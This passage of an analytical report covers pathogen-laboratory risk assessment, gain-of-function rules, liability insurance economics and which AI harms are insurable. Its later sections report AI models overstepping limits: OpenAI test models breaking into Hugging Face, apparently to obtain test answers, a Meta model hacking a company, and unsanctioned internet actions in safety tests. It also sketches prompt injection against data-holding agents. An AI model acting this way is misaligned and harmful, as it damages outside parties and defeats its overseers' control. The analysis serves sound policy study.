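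A stronger and more detailed design explained part of the fall. The National Research Council called the new assessment a substantial improvement but did not believe its estimate. The council thought the department had assumed too few human errors and had mishandled failures that share a cause. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 uses will fail together once in a million uses only if their failures are unrelated. A power cut or a badly trained shift could disable both, so they might fail together almost as often as one of them fails.

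A previous outbreak also gave reason for doubt. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright research site in southern England, probably through leaking drains, and infected animals on eight farms. The Kansas laboratory went ahead anyway and opened in May 2023.

### What a host city gains and loses

Neighbours have good reasons to demand a careful risk assessment. They would be among the first people infected if a pathogen escaped, and living nearby helps them show standing in court. But they would suffer only a small part of the harm from a pandemic.

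Suppose a city of 800,000 people hosts a laboratory with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people. Suppose also that the city's death rate is ten times the world average, because the disease starts spreading there before anyone recognises it. The table values each death at $10 million, the rough American figure used earlier.

| | Host city | Rest of the world |
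|---|---|---|
| Population | 800,000 | About 8 billion |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 10,000 | About 10 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.1 | About 100 |
| Expected cost per year | $1 million | About $1 billion |

If the laboratory brings the city $20 million a year in wages and taxes, the city gains by accepting it, while the rest of the world bears 99.9% of the expected loss. The risk to each resident is about 0.1 in a million per year, roughly the level at the outermost contour Ireland draws around a chemical plant. A council that considered only its own residents could reasonably approve the laboratory.

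The Kansas laboratory spreads its risk across the states of one country. Kansas has about 7% of America's cattle, so if losses were proportional to herd size, other states would bear more than 90% of them. Those states had no vote in Manhattan, Kansas, but their members of Congress could withhold funding.

When neighbours refuse a laboratory, they protect the world only if nobody builds it elsewhere. The NIH funded two large BSL-4 projects in 2003, in Boston and in Galveston, Texas. The Galveston laboratory opened in 2008 and operated while Boston's stood mostly empty. The United States had three BSL-4 laboratories when the Boston developer submitted its draft report, and ten by the end of 2017, according to BU Today. Local opposition has sometimes stopped BSL-4 work across a country. Japan built a BSL-4 laboratory in a Tokyo suburb in 1981, but residents' objections kept it at BSL-3 until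 2015, and the country had no other BSL-4 laboratory in operation.

The benefits of research also spread beyond the city. A vaccine developed in Boston could save lives in Lagos, but a neighbour who wants the laboratory gone has little reason to consider those lives. Local consent can therefore block worthwhile research as well as allow research that is too dangerous. In both Boston and Kansas, the outside reviewers did more to expose bad analysis than any local vote could have, though in Boston neighbours had to sue to bring them in.

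### Controls on the experiments

Governments can also regulate dangerous experiments wherever they take place. The American rules work mainly through research grants and focus on gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily.

On 5 May 2025, the day before a new federal policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function work. Officials suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. The White House missed the 120-day deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH,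 told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026 and bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment if they could cause serious harm to society. These include making a pathogen more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Immune systems might fail to recognise these microbes.

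If an experiment only might produce one of these results, an independent body reviews it first, normally within 90 days. Researchers decide whether their work falls under the rules, but each year the body can audit up to a quarter of the projects they declare exempt. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens, but this one can apply to any pathogen. That closes a loophole for new or overlooked organisms but leaves more to judgement. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist who sat on the Research Council's Boston committee, says it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The suspended tuberculosis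 projects support part of her complaint, since the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

The policy's largest gap is privately funded work. It "strongly" encourages, but does not require, institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. A university that takes federal money must report once a year any dangerous work that others pay for, but the policy doesn't forbid that work. It acknowledges that stopping all such research would need a new law. A separate federal programme requires any laboratory holding listed pathogens to register, whoever funds it, but a newly engineered organism may not be on the list.

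The policy also has little force abroad. The government can refuse to fund a laboratory in another country, but the laboratory can find a different funder. People far away also have no voice in the reviews. The policy encourages institutions to put local residents on their review committees, and the national body consists of officials and experts. Institutions have until about mid-January 2027 to set up their committees, so it is too early to tell how strictly they will apply the rules.

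### Lessons for AI

The developer of the Boston laboratory studied an accident involving anthrax, which does not spread from person to person, and the result was reassuring. An AI company could make the same mistake in its risk assessment by testing whether a model helps with a poison but not with a contagious disease. Under Spina's reasoning, the company would have to study the contagious case even if the chance of misuse looked remote. But that requirement came from a state law on building projects, so neighbours cannot use it to challenge the release of a model.

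Kansas is a better precedent for outside review, because Congress chose the reviewers and withheld money until they had finished, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own embedded evaluators. The Kansas risk estimate still fell from 70% to 0.11% in two years, even though the virus was familiar and the building had detailed plans. AI developers have much less experience to draw on when they estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, so a very low figure from one of them deserves at least as much suspicion as the 0.11%.

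Grant conditions leave a gap in pathogen policy for privately funded research. Most frontier AI development would fall into that gap, since private investors and customers pay for most of it. Governments could attach conditions to their own purchases of AI services, but a company could decline the contract and release the model anyway. Officials could leave Boston's finished building unused for years, but they can't keep a model out of use once its weights are public.

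The 2026 policy largely exempts AI, which is already part of biological research. It still allows purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concerns. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor how AI and biology develop together, as Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) highlighted. The funding rules apply once a researcher seeks federal money to make the organism, so they would not cover a terrorist who used the same design without a grant.

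## How liability insurance prices a hazard and where it stops

A city council that approves a pathogen laboratory has little financial reason to consider deaths abroad, but the laboratory would have a reason if it had to pay damages for them. Liability law can protect victims far from the operator if they can prove who harmed them and a court will hear the case. Insurers then charge the laboratory a premium for this risk every year, even if no court ever awards damages.

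### From damages to a premium

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% chance per year of an accident that does $10 million of damage to its neighbours. The owner is strictly liable, which means paying for harm whether or not anyone was careless, so the owner's expected cost is $100,000 a year. A better relief valve would cost $30,000 a year and halve the chance of an accident. That would save the owner $50,000 a year in expected damages, so the valve is worth buying.

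If the owner buys full insurance for a fixed premium of $120,000, the valve no longer saves the owner money, because the insurer pays for accidents with or without it. Economists call this weaker incentive to take care "moral hazard."

Insurers have several ways to counter it. If the insurer cuts the premium by $50,000 once an inspector has seen the valve, the owner will install it. The insurer can also make the valve a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the owner has removed it. A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, is a weaker incentive. With a deductible of $1 million, the valve would save the owner only $5,000 a year. So the outcome depends heavily on whether the insurer can see what the owner is doing.

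These tools work only if the owner would be liable for the harm. As Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group on AI policy, insurance without liability won't make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

### Which risks insurers will accept

In 1982 the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner set out nine criteria for deciding whether a risk is insurable. The first five concern the statistics of the losses, the next two the market, and the last two society and the law. The table applies them to a fire at one warehouse and to a pandemic that starts in a laboratory.

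| Criterion | Question for the insurer | Warehouse fire | Laboratory pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Do losses happen independently, at a rate someone can estimate? | Yes | No |
| Largest loss | Could the insurer survive the worst single event? | Yes | No |
| Average loss | Is a typical loss moderate? | Yes | No |
| Number of losses | Are there enough each year to learn from? | Yes | No |
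| Information | Can the insurer tell careful customers from careless ones? | Mostly | Partly |
| Premium | Does the price cover the insurer's costs and remain affordable? | Yes | Unlikely |
| Cover limit | Is the maximum payment enough for the customer? | Usually | No |
| Public policy | Is the cover consistent with society's values? | Yes | Probably |
| Law | Is it legal to sell the cover? | Yes | Usually |

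*Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) applied the criteria to 994 losses involving computer systems and data. It found that losses were too closely connected, data were scarce, and insurers knew much less than their customers. The cases end in 2009 and include only losses that became public, so they are a poor guide to how common such losses are today. But the connections between losses are still a problem, and a simple calculation shows why.

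### A thousand policies

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 plants like the one above, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. On average ten of them will claim, for a total of $100 million. If the accidents are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how much the total varies from year to year, is

$10 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $31 million

If one cause hits all the plants at once, the insurer still pays an average of $100 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

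European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year's reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence, so each should fail no more than once in 200 years. The last row of the table assumes investors want an extra 8% a year on that capital and excludes the insurer's other costs.

| | Independent accidents | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
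| Standard deviation | $31 million | $995 million |
| Claims the insurer must be able to pay | $190 million | $10 billion |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $90 million | $9.9 billion |
| Premium per plant | About $107,000 | About $892,000 |

Each plant is as dangerous as before, but its owner would pay more than eight times as much. Few owners would pay $892,000 a year to insure against an expected loss of $100,000.

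If the correlation between any two plants' losses is only 0.01, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always have accidents together, the standard deviation of total claims rises from $31 million to $104 million. Selling more policies helps when accidents are independent, since with 10,000 plants the standard deviation falls from 31% of expected claims to 10%. But if one cause can hit every plant at once, selling that many policies makes the worst year ten times as expensive.

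If the shared cause struck once in 250 years, an insurer could meet the 99.5% standard without holding any capital for it, then go bankrupt in the year it struck. Regulators and rating agencies therefore also test insurers against specific disasters.

Maps help insurers avoid covering too many properties that a single event could damage. In the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Managing Cyber Insurance Accumulation Risk* (2020), the risk-modelling company RMS explains that an insurer can cover earthquakes in both Japan and California, confident that one event won't hit both. The insurer also knows to be careful about covering two factories in the same river basin. The boundaries for cyberattacks are much less clear, because companies on different continents may use the same software.

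Gen Re, which insures other insurers, gives an example in *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* of a tool that recommends code containing a hidden backdoor. If the backdoor affected 4,000 customers with $2 million of cover each, the insurer could owe $8 billion. No insurer has a record of such an event, so nobody can estimate its probability. Gen Re concludes that in such cases the insurer can't rely on the price and has to decide in the policy wording whether to cover the event at all. Many insurers are excluding AI damage, and American state regulators have approved more than 80% of their requests to do so, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

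### How much cover exists

The largest single property and liability policies, for customers such as airlines and nuclear operators, pay up to a few billion dollars, according to Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Some companies hold several large policies, but Trout thinks no company's combined cover exceeds $20 billion. In 2023, all American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, meaning their assets minus what they expect to owe.

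Trout roughly estimates, from the premiums insurers collect, that their policies provide $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover in total. If so, that surplus could pay only about 2% to 4% of the total at once. This is safe for house fires and car crashes, which rarely happen all together.

The imaginary laboratory pandemic described earlier killed ten million people. At $10 million per death, the loss would be $100 trillion, about 90 times the surplus. Insurers also couldn't spend the whole surplus on one disaster, because they need it for everything else they cover.

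### When a company cannot pay

A judgment-proof company has too little financial reason to prevent disasters it couldn't pay for. Suppose a company worth $5 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $5 million. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but save the company only $2.5 million. A company that cared only about money would not buy it.

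Full insurance could solve the problem for the company above if the premium reflected the risk, because the safeguard would then cut the premium by $50 million. But the company would need five times the $20 billion of cover that Trout thinks is the most anyone can buy. With $20 billion of cover and $5 billion of its own money at stake, the safeguard would save the company only $12.5 million.

Insurance requirements can work when the sums are smaller. The economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post bonds or other financial guarantees that they would meet their environmental obligations. About 5% of producers, mostly small ones with poor environmental records, left the market, and pollution fell among those that remained. The rule helped partly by driving out companies that had never been able to pay for the damage they caused.

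BP could afford to pay for the Deepwater Horizon disaster. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. BP insured itself through a captive, an insurance company it owned, with a limit of about $700 million per event. By 2018 BP put the total cost of clean-up, compensation and penalties at about $65 billion, more than 90 times that limit. American law would have capped BP's liability for economic damage at $75 million, in addition to clean-up costs, but BP waived the cap. A judge later found BP grossly negligent, which would have removed the cap anyway.

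BP survived because it was one of the world's largest oil companies, could sell tens of billions of dollars in assets, and paid much of the bill over many years. A small company that had drilled the same well would probably have gone bankrupt, leaving victims or taxpayers with most of the cost.

BP's wealth also gave it a strong financial reason to prevent the blowout, yet it failed to do so. Trout's general explanations for such failures are that managers often hold a post for only a few years, investors watch quarterly results, and people tend to neglect very rare disasters. An outside insurer might have noticed what BP's managers missed, but a captive insurer has much less reason to challenge the company that owns it.

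Trout asked in 2025 whether AI companies could pay a sudden $20 billion liability. He thought Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft easily could, but many start-ups could not. He concluded that other problems, such as the race for market share, probably do more to make the industry careless. The start-ups' finances have changed a lot since then. He chose $20 billion because insurers could feasibly cover it. His answer would be different for a larger disaster, since a $1 trillion liability would have exceeded the net assets of each of those four large companies.

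### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Some scholars think insurers can do a regulator's work. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes for Regulation*, which condenses a 2012 paper by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, argues that government regulators generally have no advantage in gathering information and aren't paid for performance. An insurer, by contrast, loses its own money if it misjudges a factory's risk.

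Steam boilers are the classic example. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, the year after boilers exploded on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* and killed more than 1,100 people. It sent engineers to inspect the boilers it covered and required repairs. Boilers suit this approach because an inspector can find corrosion before it causes an explosion, and one explosion doesn't set off others across the country. Explosions became much rarer in the twentieth century, but state laws, engineering codes and better steel also helped, so it is hard to say how much the insurers contributed.

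Nuclear insurers also inspect plants. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers and adds surcharges to the premiums of plants that score badly. Trout reports that its ratings correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's findings, so the ratings seem to reflect real differences between plants. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. It covers only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and puts pressure on bad operators.

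*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) credits insurers with a substantial part of the nuclear industry's improvement, including a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents. But the Commission was also inspecting the plants and could close them, and the industry's institute depends partly on that threat. American Nuclear Insurers was already covering plants when Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had a partial meltdown in 1979. The industry set up its institute and the mutual only afterwards.

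Nuclear insurers seem to have priced the risk well. According to a 1981 study that Trout cites, their premiums implied about one serious accident in every 400 years of running a single reactor. A 1975 government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years, and later evidence came closer to the insurers' figure. The comparison may make the insurers look more accurate than they were, since the study appeared two years after Three Mile Island. Premiums also include a margin for uncertainty, so a high premium doesn't prove that the insurers forecast the accident rate correctly.

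The clearest statistical evidence comes from underground fuel tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied an American state that closed its public fund for cleaning up leaks and left station owners to buy private insurance. Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks, and leaks fell by more than 20%. This is good evidence that prices based on risk make owners more careful, but the study compared private insurance with a public fund that charged careful and careless owners alike, not with having no insurance.

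The objection by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors whose work Trout discusses, centers on that missing comparison. They accept that insurers sometimes reduce risk, but they think most of these efforts only limit the carelessness that insurance creates. In the earlier example, the insurer that cut its premium for the valve only restored an incentive the owner had before buying cover. Abraham and Schwarcz also point out that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety. If one insurer pays to make a factory safer, a rival can offer the factory a lower premium the next year without having spent anything.

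Insurance can also make things worse. Trout cites research that found strong evidence of moral hazard among American drivers, and other work that found insurers mostly coached the employers they covered on how to avoid being sued.

### The lessons of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that more than two decades of cyber insurance did little to reduce customers' risk. Companies had no duty to report most attacks, so insurers lacked data. Insurers judged security from long questionnaires that missed important technical details, such as how a company had set up its encryption. Insurers were reluctant to ask for more because customers might go to a competitor. They therefore set most premiums by revenue or industry, which gave a company little reward for better security.

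The lawyers whom insurers supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, because the findings might help someone sue. This reduced the damages a company might owe but kept insurers from learning how to prevent later attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have similar trouble learning from AI harms, because it may be impossible to tell whether a criminal used a model, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. They think insurers could do better with self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to provide data.

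Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and have agreed to require certain controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. He also argues that crude prices can help. Being careful doesn't lower a premium based on revenue, but the premium rises as a company grows, which discourages it from expanding a dangerous activity too fast.

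He also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, but this is weak evidence of safety. Insurers can make money by excluding the worst events and raising prices, even if their customers are as vulnerable as ever. He attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 mainly to the pandemic, which drove people to work from home on less secure systems. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, and if it began in 2019, the pandemic can't fully explain it.

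### When insurance reduces harm overall

Trout offers a theory of why the evidence points both ways. In his account, insurance reduces harm overall when the insurer's safety efforts remove more risk than moral hazard adds. He argues that this is possible only if something was already making companies too careless. When a product has small, frequent defects, customers often put enough pressure on the company by no longer buying it. Pressure is weakest for rare disasters that hurt people who never dealt with the company, so he thinks insurers can contribute most there.

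Whether insurers contribute depends on the market. Industry insiders told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million than to smaller ones. He expects the best results from a specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, with a few large customers and little competition. He also favours strict liability, because insurers then gain less by paying lawyers to argue that nobody was careless. Insurers do worse when harm appears decades later, as with asbestos, or when criminals cause it deliberately. Some research on pollution fits the theory, since insurance seems to have helped prevent oil spills and tank leaks but sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse.

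Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up that would benefit if governments adopted his ideas. He says that he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it. Dattani and Kvist, who made a similar argument with him in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, are two of the company's founders. Schwarcz co-wrote both critiques, so they are not fully independent of each other.

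Trout's theory also has a practical difficulty, which he acknowledges. Insurers least want to cover the disasters where he thinks they could do the most good. OpenAI had already been unable to buy as much insurance as it might need for ordinary lawsuits, according to Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026).

Experience with other hazards suggests that insurers can handle rare disasters they have planned for. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well, while many insurers of lost business income had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. But after a shock, insurers often leave the market. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport,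 the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Insurers returned in large numbers only after the federal government agreed in 2002 to share future losses, much as it had for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

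## Which AI harms are local and insurable today

The AI harms that have reached the courts so far usually involve a named victim, a known defendant and a loss that can be measured in money, and many would fit within an ordinary insurance policy. Few resemble the 2001 terrorist attacks, which led insurers to withdraw coverage.

### Who was hurt and who could pay

| Case | Who was hurt | Where | Who could be made to pay |
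|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot gives wrong refund advice | One passenger, CAD 812 | Canada | The airline, under a tribunal's order |
| Fraudsters fake Arup's executives on a video call | One engineering firm, $25 million | Hong Kong | The thieves, if anyone finds them |
| Parents sue OpenAI over their son's suicide | One family | California | OpenAI, if it is liable |
| Google's AI search summary allegedly defames a solar company | One firm, claiming $110 million | Minnesota | Google, if it is liable |
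| Anthropic downloads pirated books | Authors and publishers of nearly 500,000 books | Many countries | Anthropic, which settled for $1.5 billion |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Mainly one company | Wherever its servers were | OpenAI, which admitted its models did it |

CSIS uses several of these cases to show how widely AI losses vary, and attributes them all to systems that confidently generate false content. That describes the airline's chatbot, which told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip. But in the Arup fraud the deception was deliberate, and Anthropic's settlement concerned how it obtained books. An insurer would cover these losses under different policies and price them separately, so the range is less alarming than it looks.

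The suicide case will depend on whether the chatbot contributed to the death of a 16-year-old and whether OpenAI should have prevented it. Proving this may be hard, but courts face similar questions about drugs and medical care. Defamation suits also raise familiar questions, though a claim can fail even when the victim and the company are easy to identify. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement, partly because the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it.

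The copyright case had far more victims, most of whom had lost too little to sue alone, but a class action let them sue together. The judge ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books could be fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The settlement pays about $3,000 per book. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of it, and Semafor reported that some of the money would come from the company's own funds. Anthropic could afford the settlement, which equals about 9% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

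Fraud is the hardest of these harms for liability law, because the culprit disappears. Liability insurance pays people whom the policyholder has harmed, and no insurer covers criminals against claims from their victims. A company like Arup has to rely on its own crime policy. The same is true of most hacking. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig documented the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish, after a human picked the target. If such attacks become cheap, criminals will target small businesses they used to ignore. Cyber insurance would then cost more, but the losses would still be insurable.

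### What the counts leave out

The Stanford AI Index recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, 55% more than in 2024 according to CSIS. Counts like this depend heavily on news coverage. Reporters are likely to cover a chatbot that gives absurd legal advice, but they may never hear about a company that quietly settles with an injured customer, or a job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them. Databases that rely on English-language news also miss incidents in much of the world. A single entry can describe one embarrassing picture or a fraud with thousands of victims.

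A rising count doesn't necessarily mean that AI is becoming more dangerous to use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that company spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. If both figures are right, recorded incidents per dollar spent fell by more than 60%. But that rate would also fall if journalists lost interest in routine failures. Trout and colleagues are more worried about severity, noting that the worst incidents have gone from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025.

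Lawsuits are easier to count, but they are a biased measure of harm. Testudo, which sells AI insurance, found that the cumulative number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The starting number was small, since ChatGPT only appeared in late 2022, and the total includes claims that will fail. According to Carrier Management, patent and copyright claims each made up 11% to 12% of the cases. Another 10% were "personal injury" claims, which in this study meant matters such as privacy violations, so that figure is a poor measure of how many people AI has physically hurt.

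A database also covers only harms that have already happened, so if AI ever causes a catastrophe, the record will probably have looked modest until then.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into its systems. A technical timeline by Hugging Face (2026) covers about 17,600 actions the models took between 9 and 13 July, nearly three a minute. They spent about two and a half days of that time inside Hugging Face's infrastructure.

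Hugging Face had contained the intrusion by 16 July, when it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). By late July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had added a short update, with more to come (Fortune, 2026).

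The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal data sets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data, and CSIS later reported that the intruder had not. CSIS also writes that nothing was stolen, which is hard to reconcile with its own statement that the intruder stole credentials. Other outside companies may also have been affected. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on other services.

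An insurer, or OpenAI itself, should easily be able to pay for an accident like this. But nobody could have used location on 8 July to predict that Hugging Face would be affected, and it would have been no safer with its servers on another continent. The models apparently chose it as a likely source of the answers to their test.

Hugging Face also went at least five days without knowing whom to hold responsible, until OpenAI came forward, which a criminal would not have done. Even with a known defendant, compensation isn't automatic, because Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and American courts often refuse damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, which is not an estimate of the damage. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its account.

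Its own insurance might not have been straightforward either. A review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If the definition includes only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

Other developers have had similar accidents. Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had hacked an outside company during a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. That 8% suggests developers should expect more claims from strangers, but an insurer can't treat it as an accident rate for ordinary customers, who use the models for different work under different safeguards.

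### Exclusions and specialist policies

Whether a company can insure a local harm depends on the wording of its policy. Most American businesses buy general liability insurance, which pays if they injure someone, damage property or defame a competitor. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the industry, wrote three optional AI exclusions for these policies that took effect on 1 January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation arising from generative AI. Another removes only defamation and similar claims, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or finished work.

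Suppose a restaurant uses a chatbot to answer questions about allergies, and a customer dies after a wrong answer. The harm is as local as a kitchen fire, and the restaurant could be liable for it. If its insurance policy had the broadest AI exclusion, the restaurant would have to pay the damages itself, and a small restaurant might go bankrupt before the customer's family received much.

It is unclear how many businesses are in this position. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, did not know in July 2026 how many insurers were adopting them. More than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and states have approved most such requests. Approval doesn't oblige an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG, which obtained the option, says it has no current plans to use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Carrier Management, expects rapid adoption but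 notes that a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell. Some exclusions are much broader than Verisk's. One from the insurer W. R. Berkley applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleges that it used AI.

Verisk confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face came 11 days later.

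A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, the German reinsurer, has offered a policy since 2018 that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers errors such as false statements by a chatbot, with limits up to $25 million, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. These limits are large enough for the restaurant and, in principle, for a loss the size of Arup's, but Anthropic's settlement was 30 times AIUC's maximum. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks by October 2025, a fifth of that settlement.

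The cover can also exclude the loss a customer most needs insured. An endorsement from the insurer AXA XL applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. After a deepfake fraud, a specialist policy may pay to investigate the fake video, but the customer would need a separate crime policy to cover the stolen money.

### Mapping 55 threats against 26 products

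*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of this market. It lists 55 ways AI can go wrong, mostly from security catalogues, and 26 insurance products. Fourteen of the products offer AI cover, six are older types of policy such as cyber insurance, and six are exclusions. Three people separately coded all 1,430 pairings of a failure and a product from public documents, then settled disagreements by discussion. AI models helped find sources.

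| Position on the threat | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Neither covered nor excluded ("silent") | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | |

The 52.7% figure overstates how common cover is. If an insurer stated on its website that a product covered false statements by AI, Leung and colleagues counted them as covered, even though the contract might be narrower. They acknowledge this and call the figure an upper bound. They coded Verisk's exclusions as removing only three threats, although a court could read the wording much more broadly.

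The share also depends on which products the survey includes. Two of them, AIUC's policy and the cyber insurer Coalition's AI endorsement, account for 85 of the 243 covered combinations. A specialist policy with a few hundred customers counts as much as a general liability exclusion that could affect a large part of American business. CSIS reproduces an older comparison, adapted from work by the broker Aon, in which 90 of 112 combinations of AI risks and standard policies were excluded. That figure probably makes cover look too scarce, because it includes combinations that nobody would expect to be covered, such as a patent dispute under an employment policy.

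The survey is more useful for showing which threats insurers will cover. Eight products expressly cover false statements by AI, and nine cover copyright and similar claims. No product covers companies that lie to investors about their AI, but insurance has never paid for deliberate lies. There is also no product that expressly covers an AI agent that can read private data, receive untrusted content and send messages out. An attacker can make such an agent leak the data by hiding instructions in the content. Leung and colleagues think the owner should remove one of these three abilities before applying for insurance.

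They consider only one gap to be new to insurance, the failure of a single model that many policyholders depend on. None of the 26 products covers the combined losses from such a failure across insurers' customers.

### Cover that nobody has priced

Trout and colleagues say the "vast majority" of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in existing policies that don't mention AI, rather than in specialist policies. CSIS reports their figure as more than 90%. Trout and several co-authors work for AIUC and have a financial interest, but the others include insurers, academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

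Silent cover can help victims, because an insurer whose policy doesn't exclude AI may have to pay for harm it never considered when it set the premium. But the parties may spend years disputing whether it must. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies after NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack. Its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the last insurers settled only in January 2024. Policies now often state whether they cover cyberattacks, and insurers seem to be starting to do the same for AI.

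On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. In its prospectus, it warns investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It also warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

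Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors could sue over one they left out, so Anthropic's warning is weak evidence that it expects a catastrophe. The warning is better evidence about insurance, because the company knows what cover it has managed to buy. According to EconoFact, some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, but a company's reserves are unlikely to cover a loss that could overwhelm the insurance industry.

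### "Most" harms by number and by cost

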